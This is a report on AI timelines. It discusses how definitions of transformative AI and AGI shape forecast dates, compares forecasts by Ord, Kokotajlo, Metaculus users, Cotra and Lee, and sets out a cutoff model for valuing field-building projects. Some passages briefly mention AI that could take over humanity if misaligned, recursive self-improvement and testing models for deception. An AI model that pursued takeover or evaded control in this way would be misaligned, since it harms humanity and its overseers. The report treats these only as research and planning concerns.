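# Treating the arrival of transformative AI as a single date

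## Transformative AI, timelines and field-building

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. People who study AI disagree widely about when that change will come. Much of the work meant to make it go well, such as advising governments or researching how to keep AI systems under human control, takes years to produce results. People who plan and fund this work therefore often start with a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive and ask whether a project will produce results before then. Treating arrival as a single year or day is a simplification, because AI systems may gain an ability in one year, spread through most firms several years later, and change employment or the pace of science later still. Which of these dates a plan uses can decide whether a project looks worth starting.

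### What counts as transformative

Many later writers start from the definition of transformative AI that Holden Karnofsky (2016) gave for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He compared the change to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, admitted that this left much to judgement, and added a longer definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. AI systems might be able to do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a change. They might be able to perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might itself become the main driver.

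Karnofsky's tests for "transformative AI" include both capabilities and effects. The test about jobs concerns what AI systems can do, so a company could in principle pass it before any employer had changed anything, while the test about surveillance and weapons concerns what has already happened to the world. A person who gives a year for "transformative AI" in Karnofsky's sense may have either kind of test in mind.

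Karnofsky wanted a broader term than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. An AI system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it lacked many other human abilities. Convergence Analysis, a research group, also describes harmful cases that don't require AGI, such as a totalitarian state using AI to defeat its rivals and make its rule extremely stable.

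AGI has no agreed test. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead proposed a scale of performance levels, which Convergence Analysis summarises. A "competent" system outperforms at least half of skilled adults, an "expert" one 90% and a "virtuoso" one 99%, with "superhuman" at the top. The researchers thought that the competent level best matched older ideas of AGI and might already bring rapid social change. Some writers argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that the leading AI systems of the day qualified as AGI. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, disagreed in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026. He would expect an AGI to be able to run a café at a profit, for instance, and he thought current systems could not. But he said it was not unreasonable to consider them AGI.

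"Transformative" is hardly more precise. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four definitions in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who encountered Karnofsky's definition misunderstood it.

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought in March 2026, Ord sets his own threshold at changes to civilisation as a whole. Examples include AI that could take over from humanity if its goals conflicted with ours, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold for its use in planning, arguing that for many purposes people want their plans to produce results before that point. But his examples could easily happen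 in different years, since the ability to take over is a property of AI systems and mass unemployment is a state of the economy.

### Timelines, takeoff and transition

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published several. One, which Ord reproduced for Forethought, is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its peak was in 2028 and its midpoint in 2030, and its upper tail ran past 2050.

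The stated level is usually a milestone, one defined event in AI progress that people can forecast. In 2023 the forecasters Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each estimated the year when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of then-current fully remote jobs. Fully automated AI research is another milestone, and the same person may expect it years before or after the remote-job milestone.

Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Ord described two pictures of it to 80,000 Hours. In the first, developed around 2000 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, a program that is good at improving code repeatedly improves its own, perhaps a thousand times in a day, and far surpasses human ability before anyone can step in. In the second, which AI companies now describe, thousands of human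 researchers gradually hand over more of their work to AI systems, starting with programming and simple experiments. Ord's colleague Tom Davidson takes a position between the two. According to Ord, Davidson thinks the most likely outcome is about five years' worth of AI progress in one calendar year, a figure Ord called guesswork, followed by a levelling off.

Takeoff concerns what AI systems can do, while the transition is the period in which the world changes, from the first transformative effects of AI to the time when most of them have occurred. Convergence Analysis points out that the date on which someone develops transformative AI is not the date on which it transforms society. A company first trains, tests and releases a system. Other firms then build it into their products, organisations buy those products, and people gradually change how they do their tasks. The industrial revolution,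 one of the two revolutions Karnofsky uses for comparison, was also such a transition. Steam engines and later electric machines took over work from people and animals across generations, not on a single date.

The gap need not be long, and Convergence Analysis gives two reasons to expect a short one. People have adopted recent technologies faster than earlier ones. And if transformative AI took the form of general agents acting on their own, the pace would depend much more on the agents' goals and abilities than on how quickly customers adopted them.

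### Projects that take years to pay off

Field-building increases the future supply of safety and governance work by training people, founding organisations and opening new areas of research. AI governance, the study of how governments and other institutions should manage AI, is a recent example. Ord recalls having to ask Allan Dafoe what he meant by the phrase when they met about ten years ago. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their advice.

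Work like this takes a long time to produce its first benefits. Ord estimates a lag of about five years for a book, which includes planning it, finding a publisher, writing it, getting it published, and then waiting a year or more for it to have much effect. A doctorate, a new organisation, or a career that leads to a senior post in government also takes years. The benefits of a successful field or organisation then keep growing after they begin. Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, in 2009. Dozens of people were working on such projects about five years after Ord first had the idea, and more than 10,000 people have now joined.

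Someone considering a project of this kind has to decide whether to start work that needs five or ten years to pay off when transformative AI may come sooner. Ord complains that some people who expect AI soon have told everyone to do only work with demonstrable results within about twelve months. Wiblin replied that he had not heard anyone go quite so far, and suggested that such statements came from exasperation with slow-moving governments. Ord guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

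### An uncertain date and a drawn-out event

The phrase "when transformative AI arrives" can involve two different simplifications. One reduces uncertainty about the timing to a single year, as when a forecaster says "2030" but means the middle of a range several decades wide. The other treats something that takes years as if it happened in a moment, and it is the subject of this report.

People confuse the two mistakes because naming a single year makes both at once: it ignores uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive, and it ignores how long the arrival will take. A probability distribution over the year of arrival, *T*, corrects only the first. A person can spread their probability for *T* over forty years and still assume that safety work has its full value until *T* and none afterwards. To describe a drawn-out transition, they need at least the year *S* in which the first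 transformative effects appear and the year *E* by which most of them have occurred. The length of the transition is *E* − *S*, which no distribution over *T* alone contains, however wide. Conversely, someone could feel certain that the transition will run from 2029 to 2041. That forecast would be rash, but it would still treat the transition as a process.

Suppose a student begins a doctorate in AI governance in late 2026 and expects to finish in 2031. If she believes that transformative AI will arrive in 2030, she will conclude that her degree would come a year too late to be of any use. If she replaces 2030 with a distribution, she will see some chance that she finishes in time. If she also treats the arrival as a period rather than a moment, she can consider that the first large effects might appear in 2030 and most of the rest by 2038, in which case she would graduate while governments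 were still making the decisions she had trained to advise on. Her advice might be less useful by then, because governments had already made the most important choices, or more useful, because officials had finally begun to listen.

To explain how a government should treat an uncertain forecast, Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. An eruption is sudden, and the mayor doesn't know when it will happen. But Ord compares the arrival of advanced AI itself to hikers climbing a mountain through a cloud. They notice a faint haze, which gradually thickens and then thins. They can't point to the step where they entered or left the cloud, even though they were inside it at some point and were plainly above it later.

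Ord compares AGI to a cloud that hikers climb through, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to the clear air above. He argues that a concept can be useful without a sharp boundary. The hikers roped themselves together because they expected poor visibility, and they packed cameras for the view. But the concepts were most useful on the ground, while they were planning the route, and least useful in the thin mist at the cloud's edge, where they could have argued for an hour about whether they were inside it. He thinks we are already in the mist at the edge of AGI, which is one reason he prefers to forecast a higher threshold.

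Ord does not dwell on it, but the hikers could settle their argument about the boundary by agreeing that "inside" means a visibility below ten metres. A forecaster does the same in choosing a milestone. The hikers' definition would give them an exact time of entry, but it would not shorten their walk through the mist.

Ord's own reasoning avoids one simplification but keeps another. Robert Wiblin's summary of the interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), lists both "discarding the error bars" and "Assuming capabilities arrive together" among the common mistakes. Ord's personal range for transformative AI runs from three years to a hundred. Yet when he works out whether a five-year project is worth starting, he treats the chance that transformative AI has come within five years, about one in five, as the chance that "everything's moot". His essay makes the milder claim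 that plans that come to fruition after the threshold are "likely to be significantly disrupted", in which case they may keep part of their value rather than lose all of it.

His reason for the harder version is that he sets his threshold high, at AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Crossing it means the world is already changing, not merely that a capable system exists. The higher the threshold, the more plausible it is that little useful work remains to be done after it is crossed. But large effects may come well before then, and a single date set at the threshold leaves them out.

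### Why people use a date

A single year such as "2030" is easier to fit into a headline or a conversation with a minister than a probability curve. But Ord points out that a listener who hears "four years" takes it to mean between three and five, and that most people feel entitled to complain if the event has not happened by the named year. He expects such complaints about *AI 2027*, which offered an illustrative scenario that many journalists reported as a firm prediction.

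Forecasters also need something they can score. If one person says that AI will be able to replace nearly all remote workers by 2032 and another says 2045, we can eventually tell who was closer, provided they agreed beforehand on what would count. Ord notes that forecasters pride themselves on making claims that can prove false by some date. He dislikes forecasts of when companies *could* build transformative AI if nothing got in their way, because after a war or an international ban, the forecaster could always say that the conditions had not held.

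People also want a deadline to plan around. Ord told Wiblin that the main role of a transformative AI forecast in people's thinking is to mark the time by which they need to have had their impact. Wiblin likewise spoke of a deadline for working out how to coordinate or how to build such systems safely. In the volcano story, which plans make sense depends on the deadline. With one year, the town can only prepare an evacuation, but with ten it can build earthworks to divert the lava.

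Of these uses, setting a deadline depends most on transformative AI arriving at a single moment. Two forecasters who bet on a remote-jobs milestone need only agree on the year AI passed it. A planner who uses that year as a deadline must also believe that safety work loses its value in the same year.

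## Why forecasts of the same arrival give different dates

The year a planner treats as a deadline usually comes from a forecast, and a forecaster has to make several choices to reduce a long process to a single date. She picks a property of AI systems or of the world, decides how much of it counts as arrival, writes a test for that amount, and summarizes her uncertainty about when the test will be met as one year. Two forecasters with the same expectations for the next thirty years can make these choices differently and publish dates a decade or more apart.

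### From a process to a date

AI could gain some of the abilities that forecasters track much sooner than others. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the research group METR, and Lee argue about "self-sufficient AI". Cotra uses the term for AI systems with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died. Reaching that point depends on mining and machine repair as much as on intelligence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose forecast Ord cites in his essay for Forethought, is forecasting AI that learns on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar occupation, which doesn't require robots.

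After choosing a property, the forecaster sets a threshold. Suppose AI systems could do 40% of remote work at the start of 2026 and gained five percentage points every year. A forecaster who set the threshold at half would give 2028, and one who set it at 99% would give 2037, though both expected the same progress. Real progress may also slow near 100%. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who debated Cotra, recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago. People thought they could extrapolate to 99.99%, but the date proved very hard to predict.

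A threshold such as "general intelligence" can't be checked directly, so forecasters have to write a test for it. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has two much-cited questions that do this. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the easier one. It was once titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and that version required a single system to pass four tests. The system must pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award. It must score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. It must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It must also learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

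Someone who saw the old title and then the new one could easily have thought the same tests described two different events. The tests also include conditions that have little to do with general ability. For example, the SAT rule allows fewer than ten past exams in the training data, so a system trained on much of the public web might not qualify even if it were excellent at mathematics.

The harder question asks about the "first general AI system". *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, sets out the criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions across many academic subjects with 90% average accuracy, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with one answer to each. Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it must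 also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or something equivalent. The forecast date therefore depends partly on progress in robotics, since an AI system that surpassed every scientist but could not control a robot would not meet the criteria.

The rules for settling the easier question also affect the date. Metaculus will record the day anyone first publicly described the winning system, even if judges only confirm its success later. This may help explain why, on 26 October 2026, Metaculus users put a quarter of their probability before 23 September, more than a month earlier. A system announced before then could still turn out to have passed. Or some users may have left old forecasts in place.

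Finally, the forecaster reports a single number, usually the median, which is the year by which she thinks arrival is 50% likely. Ord shows in Forethought how much a single number can leave out. Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top experts peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have happened by then. His forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% in later ones. A government that planned only for the next term would cover the most likely case but ignore almost two-thirds of his forecast.

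Summarizing a forecast by its mean or its median can give different dates. Most of these distributions have a long tail of later dates, which makes the mean later than the median. For the harder question, Manifold displayed an "expected" year of 2036, while the Metaculus median was November 2030 under the same criteria. Different participants and forecasting dates may explain part of the gap, but the mean and median would differ even if the participants agreed entirely.

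### What the forecasts are about

The table lists some forecasts with the events they refer to. The Metaculus figures are from late October 2026. The forecasts by Amodei, Kokotajlo, Patel, Ord and Erdil come from Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought, though some are older than the essay. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made his in January 2025.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
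|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026–2027 |
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general AI": Turing test, pronoun puzzles, SAT mathematics and an Atari game | Median September 2027; middle half of the distribution September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus users | "First general AI system": harder Turing test, model car, academic questions and programming | Median November 2030; middle half March 2028 to October 2036 |
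| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval 2027 to after 2050 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that learns on the job as well as a human in any white-collar work | Median 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
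| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | 50% within 10 years |
| Timothy B. Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Median 50 years; under 10% within 20 years |

Ord's median is later than Patel's partly because Ord is forecasting a larger event. Someone could hold both views, expecting AI that learns on the job by 2032 and a doubled rate of scientific progress six years later. The order of the dates in the last column therefore may not match how excited these people are about AI, and we can't tell from the table alone whether Ord and Patel disagree about anything.

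The spread within each forecast is also large compared with the distance between the medians. Ord's 80% interval begins around 2029, before Kokotajlo's median, and Kokotajlo's runs past Erdil's median. In 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Forethought, the researchers' combined forecast was about 30% sooner in the second survey, but their 80% intervals still ran from years to centuries.

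### One forecaster, two events

Comparing forecasts by the same person or group shows the effect of definitions more clearly, because the forecaster's general view of AI stays the same. On Metaculus, the median dates for the easier and harder events are three years and two months apart. About 1,800 people had forecast the easier event and 1,900 the harder one, and the two groups probably overlap a good deal. Most of the gap therefore likely comes from the different tests, including the model car.

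The gap between the two medians has narrowed. In late October 2025, the median was 17 October 2027 for Anthony's question, the easier of the two, and June 2033 for the harder one. A year later, the first had moved about six weeks earlier and the second more than two and a half years earlier. A reader who followed only the easier question would have thought that forecasters had barely changed their minds.

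Metaculus users have also forecast the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI, with a median of 28.1 months. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the "first general AI system". Medians can't strictly be added this way, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. Still, superintelligence could come first, since an AI system might become far better than people at intellectual work before anyone got it to build the model Ferrari that the general AI question requires.

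During their debate, Cotra and Lee considered a weaker event, in which AI systems make all the decisions and keep themselves going by directing unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee thought this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people can do at a reasonable cost, so his dates differ because they are for different events. The weaker event also needs a threshold for how many people the AI systems depend on. Cotra suggested that an AI civilisation might need only a thousand people, or perhaps a few thousand, while Lee thought it would take tens of millions.

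Sometimes a forecaster changes both the event and the date. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 for AI that could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of the time. His more recent median is 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord writes in Forethought that Kokotajlo's timelines have lengthened a little, but the three-year gap between these medians can't be used to measure that change because the second event may be harder to achieve.

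Amodei's forecasts also changed within a month. In January 2025 he forecast AI smarter than almost all humans. In February he forecast a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and its profound economic, social and security implications, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Unlike the first forecast, the second covers AI's effects on the world as well as its abilities.

Cotra's and Lee's medians are forty years apart, even though they are forecasting the same event. They disagree first about robots. Cotra thinks the main limit is the AI that controls them, and she notes that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind, especially the hands. He also stresses the cost of repairs, since a robot that has to return to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor won't pay for itself. He expects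 it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable robots.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suspects that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, even with all the textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on such knowledge because it's profitable, and that very capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She also considers it possible that superintelligent systems could do without humanoid robots by designing small self-replicating machines based on biology. More precise wording would not bring the two medians together. But Lee and Cotra largely agree on what to watch, such as the number, ability and cost of humanoid robots over the next two or three years.

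### Three kinds of definition

Clearer tests would remove some of the confusion, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025) that no definition of AGI serves the purpose for which people want a date. They compare AGI with nuclear weapons. The first bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether an explosion had happened, and the bomb had an immediate effect on the war. They argue that AGI has neither feature.

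Some definitions refer to AI's impact. OpenAI's 2018 version describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor approve of its focus on impact, but point out that it describes the world rather than the AI system. Whether AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether society allows AI systems to run large experiments on people. No laboratory can test that in advance, so the answer emerges only after the technology has spread. Karnofsky's test about jobs has a similar problem, since by their argument nobody could know that a system had passed it until employers were using the system widely.

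Another kind of definition depends on what goes on inside the system, such as whether it understands cause and effect or plans as people do. Researchers can't observe these qualities directly, so they test behaviour instead, and engineers have repeatedly built systems that pass such tests without having the qualities. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI is likely to transform society long before it resembles a human mind in every respect. Even a reliable test of internal qualities would therefore give a later date than the one a planner needs.

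The most common kind of definition refers to behaviour in controlled tests, including benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems. Benchmarks give clear dates, but developers can improve scores without making a system useful outside the test, and success on exam questions doesn't show how much work the system can do in a hospital or a law firm. The Metaculus questions are mostly of this kind.

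The three objections show that no definition offers both a clear date and a close link to impact, which is narrower than the claim in the essay's title. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that nobody should act on a declaration of AGI also depends on two premises, that economic effects will take decades to appear and that people can control AI whatever its abilities. Others reject the first premise. A group of only 35 Metaculus users forecast average world economic growth of 7.4% a year five years after AGI. By comparison, Narayanan and Kapoor say that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3%.

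Narayanan and Kapoor also leave room for one sort of milestone, AI systems improving themselves faster and faster. They admit that they could be wrong to doubt it, and they want early-warning systems for it in particular. They say definitions of AGI don't capture such self-improvement, because either could arrive while the other was still far off.

### A formal version and its limits

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) tries to turn the problem of defining AGI into theorems. It writes the claim that a system is an AGI as AGI(*A* | 𝒯, *μ*, Π, *B*), where *A* is the AI system, 𝒯 a family of tasks, *μ* the probability of meeting each task, Π the scoring method, and *B* the budget of computing, time and other resources. The system must satisfy nine axioms. The breadth axiom, for instance, requires the system to reach a set score with probability at least 1 − *δ* on a task drawn at random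 according to *μ*, where *δ* is the failure rate the definition tolerates. Majumdar argues that without *μ*, the statement "this is AGI" has no definite meaning.

He concludes that treating AGI as a milestone that arrives at a particular time is a category error, but his theorems support less than that. One is that a system can count as an AGI under one mix of tasks and fail under another. He proves this by comparing an exam made up entirely of one task the system does well with an exam made up entirely of one it does badly. This shows that the mix matters in principle, but it gives no reason to think that two broad, realistic mixes would produce different verdicts about the same system.

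In another theorem, Majumdar says that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can turn an AGI into a non-AGI, but his proof moves more weight onto failed tasks than the tolerated failure rate *δ*. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and the system currently fails on 1%, at least four percentage points of the mix must shift towards tasks it fails to break the axiom. That would be a noticeable change in what people ask AI systems to do. An arbitrarily small shift is enough only for a system already at the 5% limit. The theorem on robustness has a related flaw. Its proof counts any failure as a violation, although the robustness axiom permits some, so the argument works only if the tolerance is zero.

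Majumdar also claims that no computer program can correctly certify AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem covers programs that may run forever. But Majumdar's AI systems have fixed budgets, so an examiner could run a system on each task in any finite list until the budget ended and count the successes. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every system, so people can still test a particular one.

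A forecast of "AGI by 2030" is incomplete until the speaker says which tasks the system must do, how they are scored and what resources it may use. The questions on Metaculus mostly specify these things, so Majumdar's objection doesn't apply to them. It does apply to a headline that quotes the median date but leaves out the requirements, such as assembling a model Ferrari.

His notation also exposes a choice that many forecasts leave unstated, which is whether to count a fixed list of jobs or whatever jobs exist at the time. As AI takes over some work, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to work that it can't yet do, so under the second definition AI might never be able to do "most jobs". Karnofsky avoided this problem by specifying the jobs of 2016, and the 2023 forecasts of remote work specified the jobs that existed then. A fixed list makes the event possible to reach and to date,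 but by 2040 a list from 2016 may no longer describe the economy.

### Disputes over whether it has already happened

People have already disagreed over whether particular systems count as AGI. When OpenAI released o3, a model that can search the web and use other tools while it reasons, the economist Tyler Cowen said that if AGI is something you know when you see it, he had seen it. The business professor Ethan Mollick called o3 a jagged AGI, meaning that its abilities were very uneven. Others thought the improvement was marginal. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that the two sides had different kinds of work in mind, and that the gap between general ability and useful products varies greatly between them.

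They imagine a much better version of o3, with no new scientific ideas behind it, that always finds the right web page and can run any code it needs. It would play chess at a superhuman level by downloading a chess program. It would probably satisfy some definitions of AGI, but it couldn't learn new skills from experience without an update to its training, and it would probably do badly at many real jobs. The *Nature* article of February 2026 continued the same dispute with newer models.

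A company's announcement that it has built AGI doesn't settle when AGI arrived. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it, and the answer was no. Other companies, or OpenAI at another time, may decide differently. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI firms' leaders have promised AGI within a few years and have strong commercial reasons to declare that some near-future system is AGI.

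A developer's declaration could even set the arrival date in a forecast. According to Manifold, the harder Metaculus question can resolve through a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The word "credible" gives some protection against unfounded claims, and the developers would have to claim success on the listed tests, not merely use the label AGI. But the question could still resolve without anyone seeing a robot build the car.

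### Planning with a vague threshold

Ord accepts that these concepts are vague but still wants forecasts because people, like the hikers in his analogy, have to prepare from a distance. He is mostly answering a different question from Narayanan and Kapoor. They ask what a business or government should do on the day a company announces AGI, and answer that it need not do anything in particular, whereas Ord asks what people should do years beforehand. At that distance, being wrong by a year or two about when the transition begins matters much less, so both answers can be right. They still disagree about whether a dangerous period lies ahead at all, since Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a point in AI development at which humans can no longer stay in control.

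Ord chose his threshold because it is useful for planning, and other planners can choose among the events in the table the same way. A researcher who wants to develop a method for controlling AI before any system could take over should use something like Ord's threshold. Someone training to advise a government on mass unemployment needs a date for effects on the labour market, which might fall before or after Ord's. The median for weakly general AI, September 2027, would mislead them both, because the Atari game and the SAT exam have little bearing on when their work would come too late.

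## How a single arrival date sets the value of field-building

To estimate what a slow project is worth, a planner who has settled on an arrival date, or a distribution over dates, also needs to know how long the project takes to produce its first benefits. The usual calculation counts benefits in full if they come before transformative AI arrives and ignores any that come later.

### The cutoff model

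We can call this calculation the cutoff model. Let *T* be the number of years from today until arrival, which is uncertain, and let *L* be the payoff lag, the number of years between starting a project and its first benefits. Some projects deliver their benefit all at once, such as a report that has to reach a minister before a particular vote. If that benefit is worth *B*, the project is worth

*B* × P(*T* > *L*),

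where P(*T* > *L*) is the probability that arrival comes after the payoff.

Other projects, such as a training programme, go on producing benefits. If a programme yields *b* every year from year *L* until arrival, it is worth

*b* × E[max(*T* − *L*, 0)],

which is *b* times the expected number of years between the first benefits and arrival. The "max" makes an arrival before the payoff count as zero years rather than as a negative number.

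Suppose that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 4 years or in 20, and that a project takes 5 years to pay off. If the benefit comes all at once, the project is worth half of *B*. If the benefit is steady, it lasts either 0 or 15 years, for an average of 7.5. If the planner instead uses the average arrival date, 12 years, the one-off project is worth all of *B*, while the steady benefit lasts 7 years. With a single date, a one-off project is always worth either all of *B* or nothing. For steady projects, using the average date never overstates the value, and it understates it whenever arrival might come before the payoff.

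The formula for steady benefits also puts a lot of weight on very late arrival. Ord gives a 10% chance that transformative AI is more than 100 years away. In that case, a project with a 5-year lag would have at least 95 years to run, which alone adds at least 9.5 years to the expected total. Few organisations stay equally useful for a century. A more careful version would reduce the yearly benefit over time, as people retire and research goes out of date.

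### Ord's book

Ord applied the model to his own work. When he started writing *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, he wasn't sure he should, because AGI might be too close. He finished it in time, and people who now work on these risks have told him that it inspired them. He then thought for a while that it was too late to write another, but changed his mind after doing the calculation he describes in his essay for Forethought. With a five-year lag and a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives sooner, the project keeps 80% of the value he would have given it if he had ignored AI.

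A ten-year project would keep a little over half its value on the same forecast, since Ord's median is 2038, twelve years after the essay. So if the alternative has its effect at once, a five-year project is the better choice when it would be more than 1.25 times as good, ignoring the risk of finishing too late, and a ten-year project when it would be about twice as good. Ord thinks it is not uncommon for a person's best option to be several times better than the next one. But he expects AI safety and governance to attract more people later, which makes direct work now worth more than the same work in a few years. He says this effect is sometimes larger than the risk of finishing too late.

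The same book has a much lower value under Kokotajlo's forecast. The forecast puts between 37% and 50% of the probability on dates more than five years away, so the book would keep a share of its value in that range.

All these figures are based on a late book being worth nothing, which is harsher than Ord's wording. If a late book kept half its value, the project would keep 90% of its value on his forecast instead of 80%, which would hardly affect his decision. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the same change would raise the figure from less than half to about 70%. The sooner a person expects AI, the more her answer depends on how much value late work keeps.

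Ryan Kidd (2023), in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI*, suggested a rougher version for people choosing a career. A person estimates the probability that AGI will arrive in 2027, in 2032 and in 2042. For each year, she writes the plan she would follow if she were certain AGI would arrive then, and estimates how much that plan would lower the risk of catastrophe. She multiplies each reduction in risk by the probability of its year and follows the plan with the highest result.

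Suppose she gives 2027, 2032 and 2042 probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and rates the plans for those years at 5, 10 and 12 points. Multiplying each rating by its year's probability gives 1.5, 4 and 3.6, so she follows the plan for 2032. But a plan that pays off by 2027 would usually still do some good if AGI came in 2042. If she counts a plan's full value whenever it pays off before AGI arrives, as the cutoff model does, the values are 5, 7 and 3.6. The plan for 2032 still ranks first, but the plan for 2027 moves from last to second. One commenter raised the separate problem that a person who imagines being certain of a year has no reason to plan work that would improve her forecast.

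### How long projects take to pay off

Planners can estimate *L*, but not *T*, from experience because many projects have already produced results. A doctorate takes three or four years in Britain and often five or more in the United States. Careers are harder to time, as the histories in Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) show. Bergal makes field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

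One of her examples is Marius Hobbhahn. In his first week at university in 2015, someone gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about AI risk. He took degrees in cognitive science, computer science and machine learning, and began a doctorate to prepare for safety work. In 2022 he started doing safety research on the side with a personal grant. He paused the doctorate, joined a research fellowship called MATS in early 2023, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The lag between field-building and its result depends on whose project we are valuing, since Apollo was founded eight years after he was given the book but only about one year after he received the grant.

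Ord's estimate for books fits at least one case. Kidd says *The Precipice* (2020) convinced him that AI was the most pressing threat to humanity's survival and that he should work on it immediately. He has helped lead MATS since late 2022. In 2023, Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and 12 listed Ord's writing among the four main influences on their careers. University groups were the most common influence, at 25%. Bergal says the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, which means many of these influences had worked within about three years.

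The survey is weaker evidence about how much good the projects did. Coefficient Giving, which ran it, had funded many of the programmes that respondents named, and found some of the respondents through field-building organisations. The survey also left out people who read the same books and went to work on something else.

Fellowships have the shortest lags. MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks, and some stay for an extension. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61% of the 36 people in that extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and another 22% were doing some related work. Three-quarters had published results, counting blog posts and code. MATS's recruiting notice, *Apply to MATS 9.0*, reports that 80% of earlier alumni work in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded active start-ups in the field.

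Publishing takes longer than finding a job. In MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, 33% and 40% of respondents from the two newest cohorts had published something since the programme, compared with 64% to 100% in the seven cohorts before them. The earlier fellows probably published more because they had had more time. But each cohort had only 4 to 20 respondents, and successful alumni were probably more willing to answer.

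We also can't tell how many of the fellows would have entered the field anyway, or how much training they already had. A commenter on Kidd's post thought people overestimate how many years they need before they can contribute, and knew of a few who had done useful work in their first year. But those people generally had a background in machine learning. A participant in the discussion of Bergal's essay said people often did useful work within a year of getting involved, even some university students.

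The table shows how much of a one-off benefit survives at different lags, counting from March 2026, when Ord published his essay.

| Project | Lag | Share kept on Ord's forecast | Share kept on Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship that leads to a job in the field | Under 1 year | Over 90% | About 90% |
| Book, or a long doctorate | 5 years | 80% | 37–50% |
| Giving a student a book that leads him to found an organisation | 8 years | 50–80% | 24–37% |

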